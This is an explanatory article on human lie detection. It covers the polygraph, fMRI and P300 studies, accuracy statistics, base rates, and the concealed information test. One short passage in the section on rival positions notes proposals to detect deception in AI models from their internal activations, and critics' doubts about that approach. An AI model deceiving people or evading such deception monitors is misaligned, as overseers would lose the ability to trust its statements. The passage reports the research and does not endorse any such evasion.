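# Lie detection by brain imaging and by behavior in courts and security, and the same question for AI systems

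## What a lie-detection test claims and how its accuracy is measured

Lie detection is the use of a test or trained judgment to decide whether a person is telling the truth. For most of history, people questioned the speaker and watched. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists also began to record bodily responses. William Marston reported in 1917 that blood pressure rose when people deceived, and such work led to the polygraph, popularly known as the lie detector. Researchers later turned to the brain. They published tests based on its electrical activity from the late 1980s, and since about 2001 they have also used scans that track blood oxygen. Police use lie-detection tests to guide investigations, security agencies use them to screen applicants and staff, and lawyers sometimes try to bring the results into court.

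Much of the vocabulary for judging these tests comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and sonar and medicine later adopted. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review focused mainly on security screening, applied that vocabulary to the polygraph. The same terms work equally well for a brain scan or a detective's hunch.

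### Lies, deception and honest mistakes

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The most widely accepted definition is that a lie is a statement made to another person that the speaker believes to be false and intends that person to believe. Under this definition, a true statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive with it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, for example, a prisoner lies when he sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for a comrade he thinks is somewhere else, even though the comrade happens to be there.

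A false statement also need not be a lie. In 1984 a man broke into the home of Jennifer Thompson, a student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her. Ronald Cotton heard that the police suspected him, went to them to clear his name and gave a detailed account of where he had been. The account was wrong because he had mixed up his weekends, he explained in CBS News' *Eyewitness* (2009), and the police took the error for a lie. Thompson, "absolutely certain", picked him out of a line-up. A jury convicted him in January 1985, and he stayed in prison until DNA evidence cleared him in 1995, according to the Innocence Project's *Ronald Cotton*. Neither of them had lied, so a perfect lie detector would have shown that Cotton was not lying about his alibi, but it would also have passed Thompson's mistaken identification as truthful.

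Deception is a wider term than lying. It means causing a false belief on purpose, whether by lying, leaving something out, or saying something true but misleading. The standard example in American courts is the testimony of Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy proceedings. A lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the federal perjury statute does not cover an answer that is literally true, even if the witness means it to mislead. The justices held that the lawyer was responsible for asking a more precise question. A test for deception should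 flag Bronston's answer, even though a test for lies in the strict sense should not.

Credibility assessment is any procedure for deciding whether to believe a person's statement, so a juror watching a witness is doing it too. The phrase also has a narrower official use, which the Pentagon introduced in 2007 to cover methods beyond the polygraph, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program* (2007). The Department of Defense's *Credibility Assessment (CA) Program* (2015), which replaced the 2007 directive, describes techniques that use physiological reactions and behavior to test "the agreement between an individual's memories and his or her statements". Thompson passes under that definition too, because it compares what people say with what they remember, and their memories can be wrong.

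The dispute over how to define lying matters in practice because many laboratory studies rely on answers that volunteers falsify under instruction. On the traditional definition, a liar must intend to deceive someone. If the researcher who gave the instruction is the only listener, the volunteer can hardly intend to be believed, so the false answer is not a lie under that definition. Some philosophers, however, think that a person can lie without meaning to deceive anyone, as when a student denies cheating to a dean who plainly knows the truth.

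### What examiners measure and what they ask

An examiner can measure brain activity, bodily responses, or words and conduct. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of local brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One EEG signal of particular interest is the P300, a positive wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus and is larger when the stimulus is rare and means something to the person. The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, which it measures through the skin's electrical conductance. Examiners who study words and conduct look at faces, posture, tone of voice or the content of the person's story.

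A lie must be inferred from what these tests measure. The National Research Council noted that even polygraph practitioners do not claim that their instrument measures deception directly. They infer it from certain bodily responses, which they believe are stronger during deception than at other times.

The same instrument can be used to answer two different questions. One is whether a particular answer is a lie. The best-known format for this is the comparison question test, in which the examiner mixes questions about the crime, such as whether the suspect robbed the bank on Friday, with questions that would make almost anyone uneasy, such as whether the suspect has ever stolen a small object from work. In theory, a truthful suspect worries more about the petty theft and a guilty one worries more about the bank. The examiner compares the two reactions because people vary too much in how strongly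 they react for a single reaction to show whether someone is lying.

Examiners use the concealed information test to find out whether a person recognizes details of an event. It works like a multiple-choice exam. In a burglary case, the examiner asks where the burglar got in: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. A suspect who denies knowing anything about the burglary but reacts most strongly to the correct option in several such sets probably knows what happened. *Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test* (Meijer, Selle and colleagues, 2014) describes the aim as finding out whether crime-related information is present in a suspect's memory. Recognition does not establish guilt, since a bystander may know the same details. The examiner must also know facts about a specific event, so the test cannot be used to find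 out whether any of a thousand employees has ever passed on a secret.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the cutoff

Both kinds of test normally produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which a person fails. Sensitivity is the share of liars the test flags at that cutoff, and specificity is the share of truth-tellers it clears. Because the scores of liars and truth-tellers overlap, moving the cutoff to flag more liars also flags more truth-tellers.

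To compare tests without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"). They plot the share of liars caught against the share of truth-tellers wrongly flagged at every possible cutoff, then measure the area under the curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

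The National Research Council, which calls this figure the accuracy index, worked out what a value of 0.8 would mean. With a balanced cutoff, the test correctly classifies 72.5% of the liars and 72.5% of the truth-tellers. With a lenient cutoff, it catches half of the liars and wrongly flags 12% of the truth-tellers. With a strict cutoff, it catches 88% of the liars and wrongly flags half of the truth-tellers. The accuracy index is 0.8 in all three cases. Choosing a cutoff means deciding which error is worse, and the Council found little awareness among polygraph programs that they were making this choice.

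Examiners can differ on the cutoff without noticing. The Council describes a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz in which six interpreters read the charts of the same 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and rated each person on an eight-step scale from innocent to guilty. If all six had used the same step as the cutoff, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly flagged 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%.

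### One test, two groups

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test classifies people already known to be lying or truthful. A judge or an employer instead wants to know how likely it is that a person the test flagged actually lied. That probability is the predictive value of a flag, and it depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are deceptive.

If 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10 of them are lying, the test flags 9 of the 10 liars. It also flags 10% of the 990 truth-tellers, which is 99 people. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged are lying, or about 8%.

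If 1,000 people take the same test and 500 of them are lying, it flags 450 liars and 50 truth-tellers, so 90% of the people it flags are lying.

| | 10 liars in 1,000 | 500 liars in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 9 | 450 |
| Truth-tellers flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged person is lying | 8% | 90% |
| Liars who pass | 1 | 50 |
| Truth-tellers who pass | 891 | 450 |

The general rule is:

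predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

This test is nine times as likely to flag a liar as a truth-teller, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is lying by nine. It raises those odds from 1:99 to 1:11 in the group with few liars, and from 1:1 to 9:1 in the other group. For at least half of the flags in the first group to be right, a test with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99%, which means wrongly flagging no more than 9 of the 990 honest people.

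In both groups the test classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly. A seller could truthfully call it "90% accurate" to both a police force and a weapons laboratory, even though its results would be very different for each. A test can also have a high percentage of correct verdicts and still miss most of the people it is meant to catch. In one of the Council's hypothetical examples, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a test is right about 99.5% of the time, but 8 of the spies pass. Examiners can also raise their percentage by calling the hard charts inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine sets of results from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of charts without a verdict ranged from zero to half.

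### Getting the right answer and knowing why

All the figures so far concern what the Council calls criterion validity, which is how well a test's verdicts match the facts. Construct validity, a separate property, is whether a test measures the process it is said to measure, and not something that merely accompanies that process. One common theory of the polygraph has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: lying causes psychological arousal, the arousal changes the body, the instrument records the change, and a scoring rule turns the record into a verdict.

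A test can do well on criterion validity and still fail on construct validity. Suppose a laboratory offers money to volunteers who lie without getting caught, while the truth-tellers have nothing at stake, so the liars are tense and the truth-tellers are bored. An instrument that measured only tension would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but in a police station it would also flag innocent suspects, because they are tense too.

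The Council drew a comparison with airport X-ray machines. Screeners trust these machines partly because they have found weapons in trials, and partly because the theory of X-ray screening explains how different materials show up in the image. That theory gives screeners a reason to expect that the machine will reveal a weapon even if it is hidden in a way no trial has included.

The National Research Council accepted that a measurement may be accurate enough to be useful in a certain setting even if the theory behind it is weak. But it argued that if a polygraph performs well in a mock crime, one can conclude only that it works for people like those volunteers in situations like that one, and researchers cannot easily run trials on spies and terrorists. This objection seems decisive for security screening, but less so where investigators later learn the truth and can check the test's results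 against it. American judges face the same issue when they ask whether a method has general acceptance in its field (the Frye standard) or, more broadly, whether it is reliable (the Daubert standard).

### Ground truth and countermeasures

Measuring a test's accuracy requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. Experimenters have it in a laboratory because they told the volunteers what to do, but in real cases it is often missing. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) repeats the story of a polygraph examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that in more than 20,000 tests he had "never been shown to have made a mistake". His claim may well have been true, because an examiner's mistakes rarely come to light. Investigators tend to call for a polygraph when other evidence is weak, and they seldom look further once they have the result.

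Confessions are a flawed check on a test's accuracy because the test itself can produce them. When an examiner sees a strong reaction, presses the suspect and gets a confession, the case is recorded as a success, but nobody records a failure when a guilty suspect passes and goes home. Even a fake lie detector can produce confessions. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, 13 of 20 students admitted to having had advance information about a test when researchers wired them to a fake lie detector, compared with 1 of 20 without it. Some confessions are also false. In another study, 17% of people who saw their own supposed reaction to a question about a minor theft admitted to the theft, which they had not committed. For reasons like these, the National Research Council concluded that field studies of the polygraph tend to overestimate its accuracy.

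A countermeasure is anything the tested person does to change the test result. According to the National Research Council, a person can alter every bodily response the polygraph records by deliberate mental or physical effort, though how often this defeats a trained examiner is less clear. If nobody in a study used countermeasures, the sensitivity it reports applies only to liars who don't use them.

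### The rival positions

Supporters of fMRI hold that lying takes mental work that telling the truth does not, and that a scanner can detect this work closer to its source than any measure of pulse or sweat. Researchers who favor recognition tests would test for knowledge of the crime instead of for lying. Defenders of the polygraph can cite the National Research Council, which was critical of the polygraph but found that in people untrained in countermeasures, tests about specific incidents distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Those who study words and behavior argue that a well-planned interview can reveal whether an account is true or false without any equipment.

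Skeptics reply that none of these signals is unique to lying. The review *Deception detection with behavioral, autonomic, and neural measures* criticizes brain-imaging research for muddled concepts and for methodological flaws that other approaches share. Many courts would exclude lie-detection evidence and let the jury judge credibility. Some researchers propose detecting deception in AI models from their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes or produces text. Critics expect the same problems as in human lie detection, which are establishing which statements are deceptive and determining what the signal tracks.

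## The case for reading lies from brain scans

Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Andrew Kozel, a psychiatrist who began this work at the Medical University of South Carolina, developed the two methods that companies later sold as brain-scan lie detection. Steven Laken ran one of those companies, Cephos. Their case starts with the objection that the polygraph and similar tools "actually detect arousal and not deception", as Kozel, Laken and colleagues wrote in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* (2009). They proposed examining the brain instead, because it produces the lie.

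Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues (2002), in *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception*, gave a more specific reason. Fear and guilt vary from one liar to the next, but anyone who lies on purpose knows the truth and has to hold it back. The researchers traced this idea to Saint Augustine. If holding back the truth takes effort, the parts of the brain that control responses should work harder during a lie, even in a calm liar. A liar usually also has to keep two versions of events in mind, which strains memory.

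Some evidence from brain damage and brain stimulation supports the idea that lying depends on particular parts of the brain. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, doubt that the method will ever be fit for criminal courts. But they describe patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes who become notoriously tactless, as someone who is always frank can be. They also describe an experiment in which stimulating frontal areas from outside the skull slowed people's untruthful answers. A scan alone can record brain activity during a lie, but it can't show that the lie depends on that activity.

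### From blood oxygen to a verdict

When the neurons in a region become active, the oxygen level of the blood there changes within a second or two. A scanner can detect this change because hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. Every few seconds, the scanner records a three-dimensional image of the whole brain, made up of small cubes called voxels.

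The signal has no absolute scale, and no level of blood oxygen indicates a lie, so examiners can only compare one condition with another. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, illustrate the logic with black and white squares. If a person looks at a random series of squares that differ only in color, any consistent difference in the brain signal must come from the color. A deception experiment compares lies with truths in the same way. If the lies and truths also differ in some other way, the comparison picks up that difference too.

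A typical test has five steps:

1. The examiner prepares questions that the person may answer with a lie, and others to which the true answer is known. Each type of question has to come up many times, because the response to a single one is faint.
2. The person lies still in the scanner, reads the questions on a screen and answers by pressing a button.
3. Software corrects for small head movements and fits the person's brain to a standard template, so that the same region can be compared across people.
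4. For each voxel, the analyst estimates how much the signal rose after lies and after truths, and subtracts one from the other.
5. A rule turns the differences into a verdict.

The early studies stopped at the fourth step and averaged the differences over all the volunteers. An average can show that a region tends to be more active when people lie, but that doesn't mean anyone could use that region to tell whether a particular person is lying.

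### The playing-card experiments

In Langleben's first experiment, each volunteer opened an envelope, found a five of clubs and a $20 bill, and hid the card in a pocket. The researchers told the volunteers they could keep the money if they concealed the card from a computer that would analyze their brain activity. During a 22-minute scan, the volunteers saw a series of cards with the question "Do you have this card?" They lied by pressing "no" for the five of clubs and told the truth by pressing "no" for the two of hearts. Each of these cards appeared 16 times.

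Langleben and colleagues had usable scans from 18 people. On average, lying produced more activity than telling the truth in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps monitor conflict between competing responses, and in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. No region was more active when people told the truth. The volunteers reported no anxiety, and the regions most often linked to anxiety were not notably more active when they lied. The researchers concluded that telling the truth is the brain's baseline response, which a liar has to suppress.

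The five of clubs would have caught the volunteers' attention whether or not they lied about it, because it was the only card they had held and it came with money. Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, tried to fix this problem by putting two cards in the envelope. The volunteer denied having one and admitted having the other, so both cards mattered. The volunteers also had someone to deceive, because one researcher told them to lie about a card and a second, who met them at the scanner, told them to answer truthfully. This partly answers the complaint that a person who lies only to whoever ordered the lie isn't really lying.

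The researchers used the scans of 22 male undergraduates to build a statistical model that classified single answers as lies or truths. It classified 78% of them correctly, with a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.85. Since they had fitted the model to those same answers, they also tested it on four new volunteers. It classified 153 of 200 answers correctly, or 76.5%, but detected only 69% of the lies.

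The experiment also shows that a difference between groups of answers may reveal little about a single answer. The researchers had picked 19 brain regions because they differed between conditions across the group. The best single region had an AUC of 0.75, and 15 of the 19 were below 0.65. The model did better because it combined the regions.

The results only partly fit the theory. Once both cards mattered, people took longer to tell the truth than to lie (806 milliseconds against 717), and telling the truth activated more of the brain. At the statistical threshold the researchers had set, no region was more active for lies than for these truths. The activity they linked to lying appeared only at a looser threshold. Half of the volunteers said they had deliberately concentrated on the card they were going to admit to. Langleben and colleagues accepted that truth is not always the default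 response. They still considered lying more complex, because the activity they linked to it lay further forward in the frontal lobes, in areas involved in selecting and suppressing responses.

Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues (2005), in *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, reanalyzed the scans of the same 22 people with a classifier. They divided the brain into 560 cubes and represented each answer as 560 numbers, one for the activity in each cube. They then trained the classifier on answers labeled "lie" or "truth" to find the boundary, straight or curved, that left the widest gap between the two groups. The classifier labeled a new answer according to which side of the boundary it fell on.

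The classifier was right on 87.9% of the answers that the researchers had held back from training. It also separated 99% of the answers it had trained on, but that figure is not very informative because a method this flexible can come close to memorizing a thousand or so examples. A simpler method that could draw only straight boundaries was right 65.6% of the time, and using only the single most informative cube gave 63.1%. Most of the usable information was therefore in the pattern across the brain, and looking for one "lie region" would have missed it.

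Those held-back answers still came from people whose other answers were in the training set, and a suspect may have no such record. In a second analysis, Davatzikos and colleagues trained the classifier on 21 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 22. They averaged each person's lies into one image and truths into another, and the classifier labeled 39 of the 44 images correctly, or 88.6%. This test is more realistic, but because of the averaging, each classification relied on a card shown 24 times rather than a single statement.

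The 78% and 88% figures share a serious flaw. Volunteers pressed "yes" only for the card they truthfully admitted to having. Of the 240 cards in a session, 24 called for "yes" and 216 called for "no", including every card that a volunteer lied about. A classifier could therefore score well by distinguishing a rare button press from a common one, without detecting anything about lying. The first experiment did not have this problem, because volunteers answered "no" both when they lied and when they told the truth. Langleben's group introduced the flaw when it added the second card to solve a different problem.

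### The ring and the watch

Kozel's experiments used a staged theft. In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2005), he and his colleagues had volunteers steal either a ring or a watch. According to Scientific American's *Building a Portrait of a Lie in the Brain*, the researchers promised a bonus to anyone who could hide the theft from them. In the scanner, the volunteers denied taking either object, so they lied about one and told the truth about the other. They had to answer the same way about both objects, which avoids the lopsided button presses of the card experiment.

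For each person, the analysts compared brain activity during questions about the ring with activity during neutral questions, such as whether the year was 2004. They did the same for the watch. They then counted the voxels that passed a statistical threshold in three brain regions, and judged that the person had lied about the object with the higher count.

The researchers chose the three regions using 30 people, and the rule picked the right object for 93% of them. In a new group of 31, it was right for 28 (90%). Kozel and colleagues later repeated the test in Dallas with a different scanner and got 25 of 29 right (86%). Kozel and Laken analyzed the Dallas scans separately, using automated scripts, and agreed on every verdict. Laken had not met the volunteers and did not know what they had taken.

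This is probably the best laboratory evidence that supporters have. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen point out that brain-imaging researchers seldom repeat an experiment exactly, but here the same rule worked on two new groups of people. The researchers had a financial interest in the result. Kozel was a co-inventor on the patent application, Cephos had licensed it, and Laken held stock in Cephos. They disclosed these interests, and the automated analysis gave them little opportunity to bias the result.

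The bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment was innocent. Every volunteer had stolen exactly one of two objects, so the test only had to pick which one, and guessing would be right half the time. The 90% is therefore neither a sensitivity nor a specificity in the sense a court would need, because it does not measure how often the method would accuse someone who took nothing. When Kozel's group later included such people in a different mock crime, the method wrongly flagged most of them.

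In the studies that had reported results for individuals by 2014, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100%. The 69% came from a shortened version of the ring-and-watch test, with fewer questions and no bonus for fooling the researchers. The 100% came from volunteers who did nothing to disrupt the test, and accuracy fell to 33% when they used countermeasures. An average of these figures would mean very little, since the experiments used different tasks and measures of success.

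### Where the studies agree

If lying takes extra mental control, different kinds of lies should activate some of the same brain regions. Researchers can test this by pooling the locations of activity from many experiments and checking whether they overlap more than chance would predict. A 2014 analysis pooled 23 studies, with 28 comparisons of lies and truths and 321 points of activation. Several regions were active more often than chance would predict, including the outer part of the prefrontal cortex, the lower parietal lobe and the front of the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

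Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, pooled 45 studies and found seven clusters, again including the insula and frontal and parietal areas. The larger number of studies does not necessarily make this stronger evidence about lying, because in several of them the people in the scanner were not lying. In one they judged other people's lies, and in another they worked on logic problems about whether a statement was false.

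Meier and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which 10 of the 13 main deception-related regions were also associated with working memory, holding back a response or switching between tasks. Supporters can fairly say that their theory predicts this overlap, but critics cite it as a reason to think that the scans measure attention and memory, which people also use when they tell the truth.

### Two companies

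Universities moved quickly to patent the methods. In 2006 two start-ups began to sell scans. No Lie MRI used Langleben's method, and Cephos used Kozel's. They claimed the scans were up to 90% accurate, compared with a supposed 70% for the polygraph. Both companies offered them for court cases, hiring and national security, and No Lie MRI also proposed using them for "risk reduction in dating".

The laboratory figure of about 90% came from the experiments just described, in which healthy volunteers lied about a card or a watch and had at most a small sum of money to lose. Simpson (2008), in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, acknowledged that the approach promised to be much more accurate than the polygraph, "at least under carefully controlled laboratory conditions". Langleben (2008), in *Detection of deception with fMRI*, suggested that one reason for the excitement was that brain scanning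 still had few practical uses after a decade of rapid progress, and the public and funding agencies were starting to ask why.

The companies had hoped to get their scans into court, but judges rejected fMRI evidence of truthfulness in two American cases in 2010, including *United States v. Semrau*, and in a third in 2012. By then Langleben and Moriarty were describing the companies as exceedingly small and lacking the means to run large trials. The review *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) nevertheless names both firms among companies that have continued to advertise scans.

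### Trials instead of a ban

Some scholars responded to the companies by calling for regulation, or for a ban on fMRI lie detection outside research until it was shown to be highly effective. France passed a law in 2011 that prohibits commercial brain imaging but still allows it as expert evidence in court. Langleben and Jane Moriarty, a law professor at Duquesne University, took a different view. Although Langleben's university had licensed its patent to one of the companies, he and Moriarty agreed that the method was not ready for court. It most needed a known error rate, a factor judges consider under the Daubert standard, and a ban would not produce one.

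Langleben and Moriarty proposed publicly funded clinical trials at several research centers, like those for a new drug or medical device. In laboratory studies, researchers had mostly compared lies and truths from the same person. In the trials, researchers would mix a few liars into a much larger number of honest people, so that they could calculate predictive values as well as sensitivity and specificity. They would also vary the stakes, recruit people of different ages and states of health, test countermeasures and compare the scanner directly with the polygraph. Langleben and Moriarty expected the trials to need hundreds of participants and cost millions of dollars, though far less than a typical final-stage drug trial.

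Langleben and Moriarty also answered the complaint that nobody has found a brain pattern unique to lying. Just as doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how they work, they argued, an examiner could use a scan if trials had shown that lies and truths reliably differ under a particular form of questioning. In the previous section's terms, they were willing to accept criterion validity and leave construct validity for later. This is reasonable, but as the National Research Council objected about mock crimes, the results would hold only for cases that resemble the trials. Langleben and Moriarty thought the trials feasible, though they acknowledged that they would raise ethical problems.

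Langleben and Moriarty make a stronger case for trials than against new legislation. They opposed legislation partly because the companies were so small and partly because lawmakers had never banned the polygraph outright. But trials are compatible with a temporary ban on sales. Regulators keep most new drugs off the market during trials, and drug development is the model Langleben and Moriarty chose.

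They were more cautious than the companies about what the trials might show. They thought it unlikely that fMRI, or any other lie detector, would ever be accurate enough to screen large groups of mostly honest people. They saw more promise in criminal investigations, where a larger share of those tested may be lying.

Funding was a problem from the start, as the US National Institutes of Health did not treat deception as a health issue. Congress had set aside $5 million in the 2004 and 2005 defense budgets for a deception-detection center in South Carolina, but Langleben and Moriarty could not find any peer-reviewed publications on lie detection from the center.

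Langleben did carry out one item on the list. In *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection* (2016), he and his colleagues compared the scanner with the polygraph in a controlled, blind experiment. They used the concealed information test, so the experiment bears more directly on whether a scan can detect recognition than on whether it can detect a lie. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), written for judges, includes lie detection among the newer uses of brain evidence that judges are less likely to know. Its introduction dates the attempts to prove honesty in court with brain images to two cases in May 2010.

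## The case for testing what a person recognizes

In 1959 David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, looked for knowledge of a staged crime instead of looking for lies. His method became the concealed information test. Its best-known later advocates are Gershon Ben-Shakhar of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who has worked mostly with bodily responses, and Peter Rosenfeld of Northwestern University, who helped adapt it to brain waves.

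Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, argues that no bodily response is unique to lying, and that in a real investigation the question "Did you do it?" alarms innocent and guilty suspects alike. Lykken's test avoids this problem by comparing a suspect's reaction to the correct answer with reactions to equally plausible wrong ones. If a thief took a ring, an innocent suspect may be terrified throughout the test but has no reason to react more strongly to "ring" than to "watch" or "brooch".

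The test relies on the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or significant. The skin sweats, the heart slows, breathing becomes shallower and the pupils widen. Lykken reasoned that "for the guilty subject only, the 'correct' alternative will have a special significance". Ben-Shakhar considers this theory well supported, because reactions in the test fade with repetition and grow when the correct option is rare, as orienting responses do. But the theory does not explain why the heart can stay slow for 15 seconds after a recognized item, when an ordinary orienting response ends within about five. Some researchers suspect that the person is also holding back a reaction. If so, the test partly measures concealment as well as recognition.

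In a 1959 experiment, Lykken used skin conductance alone to identify 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime, and he flagged none of the innocent. A year later he tested 20 people on details of their own lives and identified all of them.

### The arithmetic and its assumptions

In *The Polygraph*, a debate hosted by the British security research center CREST, the psychologist Aldert Vrij illustrates the method with the O.J. Simpson murder case. Simpson denied having been at the scene, so an examiner could have asked him in which of six places Nicole Brown Simpson's body was found.

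An innocent person, to whom the six options are equivalent, has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct one. The chance of doing so on every question is 1 in 36 for two independent questions and 1 in 7,776 for five. For *n* independent questions with *k* options each, it is (1/*k*)ⁿ.

Examiners can therefore set the risk to innocent people in advance. They can't do this with the comparison question test, because nobody can calculate how often an honest suspect will react more strongly to a question about a bank robbery than to one about a petty theft.

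A guilty person will not react most strongly to every correct option either, so an examiner who insists on five out of five will miss many culprits. Suppose that a culprit reacts most strongly to the correct option 70% of the time, and that an examiner asks five questions with six options each:

| Correct options that must draw the strongest reaction | Innocent people flagged | Culprits flagged |
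|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 0.01% | 17% |
| At least 4 | 0.3% | 53% |
| At least 3 | 3.5% | 84% |

Lykken's scoring rule also gave partial credit, with two points when the correct option drew the strongest reaction and one when it drew the second strongest.

These figures hold only if innocent suspects don't know the details of the crime. A newspaper report that mentions the weapon, the room and the time gives every reader three correct answers, and adding more questions about published facts doesn't help. In two experiments that Ben-Shakhar describes, innocent people who had learned the details were indistinguishable from the guilty when they took the test right after a mock crime. After a delay they reacted less than the guilty, because they had forgotten more. One team changed the questions to ask what the suspect had done instead of what he knew, as in "Did you kill him with a knife?" This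 reduced the false positive rate among informed innocents, but only to 50%, and a later study found no benefit.

The culprit must also have noticed the details and remember them. Volunteers in mock crimes usually memorize the details and take the test immediately. When researchers waited a week or two, some details, mostly peripheral ones such as a picture on the wall, no longer produced a reaction, while central ones such as the weapon still did. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found that whether a detail was central or peripheral affected the P300 brain wave less than it affected skin conductance.

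Finally, the options must look alike to someone who doesn't know the answer. A suspect who bought a watch last week may react to "watch" for that reason alone. Examiners can reduce this risk by showing the suspect all the options beforehand and replacing any that have personal meaning. In one study that Ben-Shakhar cites, such previews did not make the test less valid.

### Reading recognition from brain waves

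In the EEG version, the person watches words or pictures on a screen. The correct details, called probes, appear rarely among irrelevant items of the same kind. A typical mix is 15% probes and 70% irrelevant items, according to *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*. The remaining 15% are targets, for which the person must press a different button to show that they are paying attention.

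If the stolen object was a necklace, the thief should show a larger P300 to "necklace" than to the irrelevant items. An innocent person should not, because to them the necklace is no different from the other jewelry.

A single P300 is hard to pick out from the brain's other electrical activity, so the analyst lines up many recordings at the moment the item appeared and averages them. Activity unrelated to the item tends to cancel out, falling to about a fifth of its original size with 25 trials and about a tenth with 100.

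The analyst then decides whether the difference between probes and irrelevant items could be due to chance. The usual method, bootstrapping, needs only that person's own recordings. A computer draws a random sample from the probe recordings, allowing repeats, and averages it. It does the same for the irrelevant items and checks which average has the larger P300. The computer repeats this a thousand times, and if the probe average has the larger P300 at least 90% of the time, the analyst concludes that the person recognized the probes.

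Another brain wave, the N400, responds to things that don't fit together. The National Academies guide for judges suggests showing a suspect a series of faces that includes possible accomplices. The N400 should be more negative for a face that doesn't belong with the group than for one that does. Investigators looking for a body could pair the word "body" with "lake" and then with "basement". The guide calls this approach scientifically promising but gives no accuracy figures. Many people associate bodies with lakes from crime stories, though, so the examiner would have to find pairs that seem equally natural to someone who knows nothing about the case.

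### Accuracy in the laboratory

Researchers often summarize these experiments with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. In 2003 Ben-Shakhar and Eitan Elaad pooled 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants and found an average *d* of 1.55 for skin conductance. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this gives an AUC of about 0.86. For the mock-crime studies alone, *d* was 2.1, or an AUC of about 0.93.

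The P300 did better than skin conductance only when the test used personal details, such as the participant's own name. For mock crimes, which are closer to police work, it did no better than skin conductance, which is much simpler to measure. These findings come from the final version of an analysis of four measures, published in 2014, which gave a *d* of 1.89 for the P300 and 1.55 for skin conductance. Ben-Shakhar had reported a larger gap in 2012, 2.55 against 1.73, but 80% of the P300 studies came from Rosenfeld's laboratory.

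Brain scans have not shown a clear advantage either. In the few studies that used fMRI for this test, average sensitivity was about 86% and specificity about 92%. Ben-Shakhar points out that researchers get similar results from EEG or from several bodily measures combined, so he doubts a scanner is worth the trouble.

Two findings suggest that the test could work even better with real suspects. The average *d* for skin conductance was 1.89 when volunteers had a reason to avoid detection and 1.45 when they did not. It was also higher when examiners asked at least six questions. Yet in two studies of Israeli police cases, the test missed 42% and 20% of the guilty, although it wrongly flagged only 2% and 5% of the innocent. The examiners used only about two questions per suspect, so these results don't show how well a full test would work. The use of so few questions also suggests that investigators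 may not have enough good ones to run a full test.

Memorized details of a mock crime also don't represent ordinary memories well. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2014), in *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories*, tested people on things they had done in daily life. The P300 perfectly separated 12 people who saw details of their own activities from 12 who saw only irrelevant items. This is encouraging, though 24 people are too few to establish a low error rate.

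### The dispute over brain fingerprinting

In 1991 Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin published one of the first P300 tests for concealed information. Twenty volunteers each took part in one of two mock espionage scenarios, then took a test on each scenario, so every person was guilty in one test and innocent in the other. Of the 40 tests, 35 were correct and 5 were indeterminate. The researchers then tested four people on a minor offense each had really committed, such as underage drinking, and on an offense someone else had committed. Seven of those eight tests were correct and one was indeterminate.

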